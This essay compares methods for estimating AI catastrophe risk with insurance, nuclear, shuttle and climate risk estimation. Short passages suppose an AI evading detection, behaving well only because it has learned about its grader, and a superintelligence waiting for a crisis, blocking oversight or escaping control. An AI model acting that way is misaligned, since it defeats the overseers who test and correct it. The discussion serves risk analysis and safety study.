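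Several other simplifications favour the proposal. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although real attacks often cluster and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. An AI system trying to avoid detection might also choose actions that people had not imagined. The paper acknowledges these problems and suggests keeping some scenarios secret. It also expects organised speculation to help less if ordinary analysts get better at noticing new dangers.

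### The terrorism exercise

The proposal copies an exercise that the US Treasury already runs with insurers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist losses with insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and it now also asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury gives insurers the wind speed and the area of contamination, and they estimate what they would owe for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

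*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It reports that participation in the existing programme has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, that at least 90% respond, and that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

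The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened. It doesn't show that they can estimate its probability, which *Dark Speculation* also requires, because the Treasury's scenario covers only losses. A detailed scenario makes losses easier to estimate but probability harder, since the chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is almost zero. Underwriters would have to estimate the chance of the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents, and make sure that no two classes overlap.

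The essay concedes that AI disasters, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and could set each other off, but it argues that the damage would still take familiar forms. For example, an insurer can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing whether a terrorist or an AI system caused the outage. This is a good argument for disasters that leave insurers and courts in place. Insured losses are a poor measure of anything worse because they leave out most of the value of the lives lost, and they would not measure human extinction at all, since no one would be left to file claims.

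Building estimates from scenarios could be useful even if the estimates are rough, because people can look through a written scenario for places where they could prevent the harm. In one scenario in *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist asks an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains. A government could monitor such requests, check laboratory supplies or warn passengers without knowing how likely the attack is.

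### What insurers' refusals reveal

Insurers specialize in pricing uncertain losses, but many are now trying to avoid covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, which together apply to bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force.

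The retreat is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. The broker Marsh would prefer narrower exclusions, and its chief executive warned that broad ones could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

The evidence suggests that insurers refused the risk because they could not calculate it, though a reader of the Carpenter essay commented that they had "already done the math." CSIS notes that AI errors and abuses have led to losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. With so few cases and so wide a range, insurers have no reliable average from which to set a price. Insurers also can't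 easily see which AI systems their customers use, or how carefully.

Another reason insurers refuse coverage is that many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year, and almost always between $70 million and $130 million. If one faulty model would cause all the claims at once, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. It might refuse the business because it lacks $10 billion, even if it thinks the price is fair.

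An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. In the 1950s insurers would not fully cover American nuclear power stations at a price the utilities could pay, so in 1957 Congress limited the utilities' liability and added government support. The accidents that insurers feared have been rare. Most AI lawsuits so far concern issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they provide little evidence about superintelligence.

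Some insurers price AI risk, mainly where they can measure it. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a customer and pays if the system does worse. Specialist insurers offer up to $50 million of cover per customer, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million. Even if these prices were public, they would reflect only what insurers expect to pay below those limits. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely the incident is.

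### What AI risk models still lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles to reliable models. Europe's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are. Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor might fail, but analysts cannot write a complete list in advance for a general-purpose AI system, because it works in open-ended settings and its errors can look like correct answers.

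Another problem is that the steps in a scenario can affect one another. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probabilities, can represent these connections. But an event with ten possible yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to supply most of them by judgement. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect connections between steps.

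Developers mostly measure what their models can do, but Touzet and her co-authors stress that a test score is an input to a risk model rather than its result. A high score on a biology test doesn't show how many people want to make a weapon, whether they could get the materials or how many people would die. *Dark Speculation* discusses a RAND experiment in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but the experiment could not show whether the same teams would find a deadlier plan later or with a better model.

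Some researchers respond by asking for less precision. A framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and her co-authors describe, assigns broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind each one. Other industries also require some guarantees that don't depend on probabilities, such as a design that rules out a particular failure. Touzet and her co-authors want such guarantees against the worst AI failures. Developers can rarely give them, because they train AI systems rather than design their internal workings.

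Nobody can yet check a model of AI catastrophe against real outcomes, but this is possible for two older technologies whose dangers analysts estimated before there was much of a record.

### Reactors and space shuttles

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first large study to use event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Its estimate for a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

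American power reactors have run for a total of about 5,000 years, with one large core melt. That rate is four times the study's estimate, but a single accident is weak evidence. If the estimate was exactly right, the chance of at least one melt was about 22%. Worldwide, reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years, in which the study's figure implies one accident. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of three or more would be about 8%, although Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American plants in the study.

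The study was probably too optimistic, but by a factor of a few rather than a thousand. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The study was better at ranking dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while the study found that small leaks and human error mattered more. The accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading their instruments. Multiplying separate probabilities can greatly understate the risk when failures share a cause, as at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors and three of them melted down.

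The estimates for NASA's space shuttle were much further apart. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

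NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. The chance of losing at least two was 39% under the engineers' estimate of the risk and about one in a million under the managers' estimate.

This example does not show that scenarios and models work better, because one of the higher estimates was an outside view with an adjustment. A safety officer started from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed, and then allowed for better designs and more careful inspection. The managers expected something much better than the record because of engineering judgement and the high standards of crewed flight. NASA later used a detailed risk model to look back at the earliest flights and put the danger at around 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about those flights.

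Two cases can't establish how accurate such estimates usually are, and people remember these two partly because disasters followed. The reactor analysts had no record of core melts, but they did have records for many of the pumps, valves and switches whose failure could cause one. AI analysts have no comparable records for most of Carlsmith's steps.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A model's probability is correct only if the model itself is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses arguments that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

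*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious error. If the chance of disaster given such an error is also one in 1,000, the total chance is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the argument's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the argument's own figure further would barely change the total, so checking the argument independently would be more useful.

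NASA's managers could have used the formula. If they had allowed a one-in-four chance that their reasoning was wrong, and used the 1 in 25 failure rate of earlier rockets for that case, they would have estimated a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the same as the engineers did.

The correction matters less for estimates in the middle of the range. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six steps are the wrong way to think about the problem. If the risk in that case is 10%, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.6%, and if it is 1%, the total falls to 3.9%. But the correction can be large for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% risk, but they allow a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case they would expect a 5% risk. Their overall estimate should be about 80%.

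The hard part is choosing *P*(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. It has to come from outside the argument, such as from a reference class, a different model or a prior. For very low estimates, this value determines nearly the whole answer, so a person who builds a detailed model to avoid choosing a reference class may still have to choose one.

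## How far nuclear weapons serve as a comparison

Before the first nuclear explosion, physicists had to judge whether it could kill everyone. Nuclear weapons have now existed for more than eighty years, so people can check which early predictions were right and how much the record since then has added to them.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) reports that as early as 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, and the heat might make light atoms in the air or sea fuse, releasing more heat that would fuse their neighbours. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, thought it "better to accept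 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

No safe experiment could settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists relied on theory. They worked through early versions of the calculation before the first test in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. The gain would come mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, and the loss from hot electrons, whose radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses the most dangerous plausible value for each unknown quantity. For example, it assumes that nitrogen nuclei energetic enough to touch would always react. That assumption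 gives a cross-section, the measure of how likely a reaction is, about 16 times the highest that physicists had measured for neutrons striking nitrogen.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material completely and put all the energy into the air. The first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the escaping radiation would also take more energy from the electrons, which would stop the reaction.

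Theory could answer this question without a trial because the physicists only had to show that the reaction would lose energy faster than it gained it. They understood radiation well enough to calculate the losses, and the size of a nucleus limited the gains, so they didn't need to know exactly how nitrogen behaves. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still didn't claim certainty. It concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. As in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, most of the remaining risk came from the chance that the argument was wrong.

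### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a new thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test's designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb yielded 15. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

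The designers' error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains.

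The laboratory that had correctly ruled out a burning atmosphere later underestimated the yield of its Bravo bomb by a factor of two to three. It had much more experience by then, as the United States had carried out 43 earlier tests, but none had used Bravo's fuel. The Bravo calculation was also more sensitive to omissions, because leaving out any important reaction would make the predicted yield too low. LA-602 could also have overlooked a reaction, but it exaggerated the danger from nitrogen so much that a modest omission would not have changed its conclusion.

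### A harm that the tests could not show

Bravo's designers knew that their bomb would produce a blast and fallout, but they misjudged how much. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) recounts that scientists did not describe another harm, nuclear winter, until the 1980s. In a large nuclear war, soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and damage ecosystems around the world, and harvests could fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

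Governments had tested more than a thousand nuclear weapons before scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could change the climate. The tests gave little evidence of this danger because they took place in deserts, at sea or underground, where there was little to burn. Hiroshima did burn, but one city produces too little smoke to change the climate. Any number of separate trials can fail to reveal a harm that appears only when many events happen together.

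Adding a missing cause of death can change an estimate of harm even if the probability of war stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 500 million people directly. The expected loss is 5 million lives a year. If there is also a 20% chance that smoke from the war would starve another 5 billion people, the expected loss triples to 15 million lives a year.

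More than forty years later, scientists still disagree about how severe nuclear winter would be (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). They cannot run the experiment, so they depend on models of fires, smoke and climate. The National Academies found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at each stage between the explosions and their effects on people. An earlier National Academies study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), advises analysts to include every class of scenario they can envision, but no analyst in 1960 could have included nuclear winter.

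### Eighty years without a nuclear exchange

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Since then, governments have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. If each year is treated as a trial, there have been roughly 80 trials without disaster. The zero-event formulas then give an upper bound of 3.7% a year and best guesses of 1.2% or 0.6%, depending on the prior.

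The record may be better measured in crises than in years, because most of the danger probably comes during crises. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the only one of its severity, though a looser definition would perhaps include three. Even three crises without a nuclear war are too few to be reassuring, because the uniform prior still gives a 20% chance of war in the next one, and the upper bound is 63%.

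Near misses can supplement the record. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman describes how American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and learned this only forty years later. According to one of the submarine's crew, the captain thought that war might have started and ordered the torpedo armed before someone talked him down.

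Near misses are hard to turn into a probability. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. A near miss can also be evidence of danger or evidence that safeguards work, since war was avoided. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks that case studies cannot give precise estimates, but that a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents and describes 14 ways that a war could start, but does not calculate a probability.

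### Published estimates of nuclear war

Hellman estimates the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war by ruling out rates that seem too high or too low. If the chance were 10% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without a war would be less than 1 in 500, so 10% is almost certainly too high. A chance of 0.1% a year would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, which Hellman finds too optimistic given how many crises have nearly led to one. That leaves about 1%, or a range of 0.3% to 3%. The record supports the upper limit, but the lower one rests on judgement. Hellman notes that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with both limits, but their agreement does not show that the judgement is correct.

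In 2008 Hellman estimated a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied four probabilities: a 6% chance per year of an event that could start such a crisis, a one in three chance that it would become a major crisis, a 10% to 50% chance that someone would then use a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. The last two ranges account for all of the 25-fold spread in his estimate, and there are almost no historical cases that could narrow them.

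*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used a fault tree to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. The researchers had data on some of the steps that could lead to a launch. From 1977 to 1983, American operators met between 43 and 255 times a year to assess possible signs of a missile launch. In some of those years they also held two conferences of a more serious kind, called when a second type of sensor seemed to confirm the first. The researchers knew of only one alarm that had led a national leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. A Norwegian research rocket caused it in 1995.

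The median estimate from the fault tree is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Much of this spread comes from steps with little or no record, such as whether a leader would launch. For such steps, Barrett and colleagues began with a uniform prior. If the only evidence is one leader who declined, that prior implies a one-in-three chance that the next leader would launch. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model leaves out many other ways a war could begin.

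When false alarms are rarer, there are fewer occasions for a mistaken launch, but also fewer past cases in which operators correctly dismissed an alarm. Operators can therefore have less evidence that a safer system is safe. With a uniform prior, this raises the model's estimate of the chance that each remaining alarm reaches a leader, which offsets part of the benefit.

Surveys give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, who were selected for their proven accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The table converts both figures to yearly rates.

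| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war following a crisis like the Cuban one | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.02% to 7% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

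The estimates are for different events, but that cannot explain all of the disagreement. Hellman's central estimate of 1% is twenty times the superforecasters' figure, even though a full-scale war is only one of the ways 10 million people could be killed. The historical record is weak evidence for which is right. The probability of eighty years without a war would be 96% if the yearly chance were 0.05%, and 45% if it were 1%, so the absence of a war favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

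People have also drawn opposite conclusions about policy from the same record. Hellman quotes two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected the country to need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity", whereas Robert McNamara, who held the post during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons "will destroy nations".

Estimates can help people choose precautions even when the overall probability is this uncertain. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts lowers the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. That comparison depends on how alarms and decision times interact, and might still be valid if the true risk were ten times lower.

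### What survivors can infer from surviving

The calculations so far treat the absence of nuclear war as ordinary evidence, with no allowance for the anthropic shadow, the lack of survivors to record the worst disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculate how far this could mislead people. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 would have an eruption and people would survive on 50 of those, leaving 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high as survivors would guess from that share.

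If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the real chance exceeds the survivors' figure by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that people should have no confidence in probability estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly cause human extinction. They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

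In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion. He argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Long survival is evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster that kills everyone has a 50% chance of striking in each period on each of 1,000 dangerous planets, and a 1% chance on each of 1,000 safe ones. After ten periods, people would remain on about one dangerous planet and 904 safe ones. All of them would see a history without disaster, and almost all would be right to conclude that their planet is safe.

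According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 applies to someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 50%. That person should expect survivors to find few eruptions in their past. But someone who only knows that there are few eruptions in their past should not multiply the observed rate by 5.5, because having survived is also a reason to think the rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so over a long record the observed rate is a good guide to the real one.

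A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that people should take their own existence for granted before weighing the evidence. The lack of past extinctions is then not evidence about the risk, since they would see the same thing whether the risk was high or low. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen Earth's inhabitants die out, so their survival is clearly evidence for the Martian that the risk is low. An Earthling who knows the same facts has no good reason to reach a different conclusion. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject parts of this argument, because they disagree about how people should reason from facts about who and where they are. But it is a strong objection, since the anthropic shadow requires people to ignore evidence that an outsider would use.

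The dispute has little effect on estimates of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably leave some people alive to record them. If *Q* were 90%, the correction in the volcano example would be only about 6%, far smaller than the disagreements in the table. The main problem with the nuclear record is that it is short. For an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, *Q* would be zero and the choice between the two views would matter much more, but there is no record to correct.

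### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

LA-602 described how the atmosphere could ignite and gave equations for the energy that would flow in and out. Nobody has equations that connect an AI system's training to what it will do once it is more capable than people. Without them, researchers who assume the worst at every step end up predicting catastrophe, so they can't use that method to rule it out. Estimating the harm of superintelligence is therefore more like predicting Bravo's yield, where one unexpected reaction could make the answer wrong. It is harder, though, because Bravo's designers understood most of the reactions.

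Weapon designers who misjudged a bomb's yield learned of their mistake as soon as it exploded. Several teams can measure the yield independently, and it does not depend on whether the explosion is a test. AI has no equivalent of the megaton, and a system's good behaviour in a test may depend on what it has learned about its grader, as it did in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

The physics of nuclear weapons is well understood, but estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely because a war depends on the decisions of leaders and officers. This applies fairly well to AI, because companies and governments decide whether to build a more powerful system, how carefully to test it and how far to trust a warning, and may have to do so while racing a rival. Such decisions can be badly informed, as they were in the Cuban missile crisis.

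Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and possible to monitor. Training the most capable AI models also takes scarce equipment, so few organisations can do it. But once a developer has published a model, or a thief has stolen it, others can copy it at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a warhead. The number of actors who could cause harm may therefore grow much faster than it did with nuclear weapons.

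The largest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI is that a nuclear weapon has no goals. In most of the accidents that worry nuclear analysts, a person or a machine makes a mistake, and another person has a chance to catch it. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms arrive at random, and concede that the risk could be higher if terrorists timed an attack to coincide with a crisis. A superintelligent system that pursued its own goals could also wait for a crisis to act, and might prevent anyone from catching the mistake. The rate at which people have caught errors in missile warning systems is therefore weak evidence of how often they would succeed against such a system.

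These differences help explain why people use nuclear history to support opposite policies on AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that AI developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, much as the wartime physicists studied the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can justify such a number. LA-602 gives some support to both views. It is a good precedent for requiring a safety argument before the first trial, but the physicists could produce a convincing one only because they understood the mechanism.

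There is a similar disagreement over how to limit the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seizing dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few actors, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that concentrating AI would create single points of failure.

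Deterrence may have helped prevent nuclear war, but even with a 1% risk every year, eighty years without one would be fairly likely. At that rate, a nuclear war in the next eighty years would be more likely than not. Deterrence works by making leaders fear what a rival would do to them. That could discourage a government from starting a dangerous AI project, but it would not restrain a system that had already escaped the government's control.

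## How far climate change serves as a comparison

The Los Alamos physicists ruled out a burning atmosphere by comparing the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. Climate scientists do similar accounting for the whole planet. The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it by radiating into space. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the loss, so the planet warms until gains and losses match again. Energy cannot vanish, so heat that doesn't escape must end up in the oceans, land, ice or air, where scientists can measure it. The same accounting applies at twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, even though nobody has lived with that much.

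### From carbon dioxide to warming

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. If nothing else changed, it would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming also changes the clouds and melts reflective snow and ice. If *g* is the combined strength of these feedbacks, the sensitivity is

*S* = 1.2 / (1 − *g*).

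A *g* of 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 3°C. Lowering *g* by 0.2 gives 2°C, while raising it by 0.2 gives 6°C. Very high sensitivities are therefore harder to rule out than very low ones, even if scientists are equally likely to be wrong about *g* in either direction.

The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) set out the first widely used range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney asked what would happen if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. The group did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn, because its members didn't consider themselves competent to forecast human society. Relying mainly on three-dimensional computer models, they estimated a sensitivity near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C.

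That range lasted for more than thirty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, raised the lower end in 2007 and restored it in 2013. The range became much narrower only in 2020, when Sherwood, Webb and colleagues formally combined the existing evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. The IPCC drew heavily on their work in 2021.

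| Year | Assessment | Climate sensitivity | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | National Research Council | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least 66% |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |

Better computer models did not produce this improvement on their own. The newest generation disagreed more than the one before, with sensitivities ranging from 1.8°C to 5.6°C instead of 2.1°C to 4.7°C. Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence: the physics of each feedback, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with any of them. The best evidence against a value above 4.5°C comes from the last ice age, because a planet that sensitive would have cooled more than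 Earth did.

Separate lines of evidence are most useful when they don't share errors. Suppose that each of three findings is half as likely if the sensitivity is very high as if it is moderate. If the findings are independent, together they reduce the odds of a very high sensitivity relative to a moderate one by a factor of eight. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, the factor might be only two. Sherwood and his co-authors therefore repeated the calculation, leaving out a different line of evidence each time. They also tried a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely, which moved the range only to 2.8–4.5°C. For a new medical agent with no patients, by contrast, two priors gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 300.

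Scientists can also compare old projections with later temperatures. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. Four more did once the researchers corrected for modellers' wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which means the physics in those four was roughly right.

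The IPCC has not revised its range since 2021, but researchers still disagree. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues used ice-age evidence to argue for 4.8°C. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues re-examined the last ice age and estimated 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4°C to 3.5°C.

### From warming to damage

The harm from climate change has to be estimated separately from the amount of warming. Economists do this with a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into a loss in people's consumption of goods and services. They have little data to fit it to. Nordhaus (2010) acknowledges in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that few studies cover more than 2.5°C of warming.

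William Nordhaus's own model, DICE, is the best known in climate economics. A version from 2008 implies that warming of *T* degrees leaves people with this share of the consumption they would otherwise have had:

1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)²).

The economist Martin Weitzman objected to using such a function for extreme warming. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that economists chose the squared term because they were used to it, and that almost any curve can fit the small losses at low temperatures. He later published an alternative with one more term:

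1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754).

The two functions give these losses.

| Warming | Loss, DICE | Loss, Weitzman's alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 2°C, no economic data could distinguish the two curves, but at 6°C the loss on Weitzman's curve is more than six times the loss on the other. Weitzman chose losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C because they seemed reasonable to him, not because he had measured them, and then found a curve that passed through both.

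The choice of curve matters even if extreme warming is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 2°C and a 10% chance of 6°C. The expected loss is 1.6% of consumption with the DICE function and 5.9% with Weitzman's. Reviewing more studies only partly settles which curve to use. *Few and not so far between*, a statistical review of damage estimates, found that counting duplicate estimates and omitting relevant variables had led to underestimates of how fast damage rises with temperature. Correcting this tripled or quadrupled the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with a 2013 version of DICE. But the size of the correction depended heavily on how the reviewers treated speculative estimates for warming above 4°C.

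Knowing the mechanism can sometimes rule out a curve even when there is no record to test it against. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that, with about 11°C to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that sometimes became too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors for more than about six hours. A curve that gives a loss of only 26% for that much warming is hard to believe, even though nobody has seen such a world.

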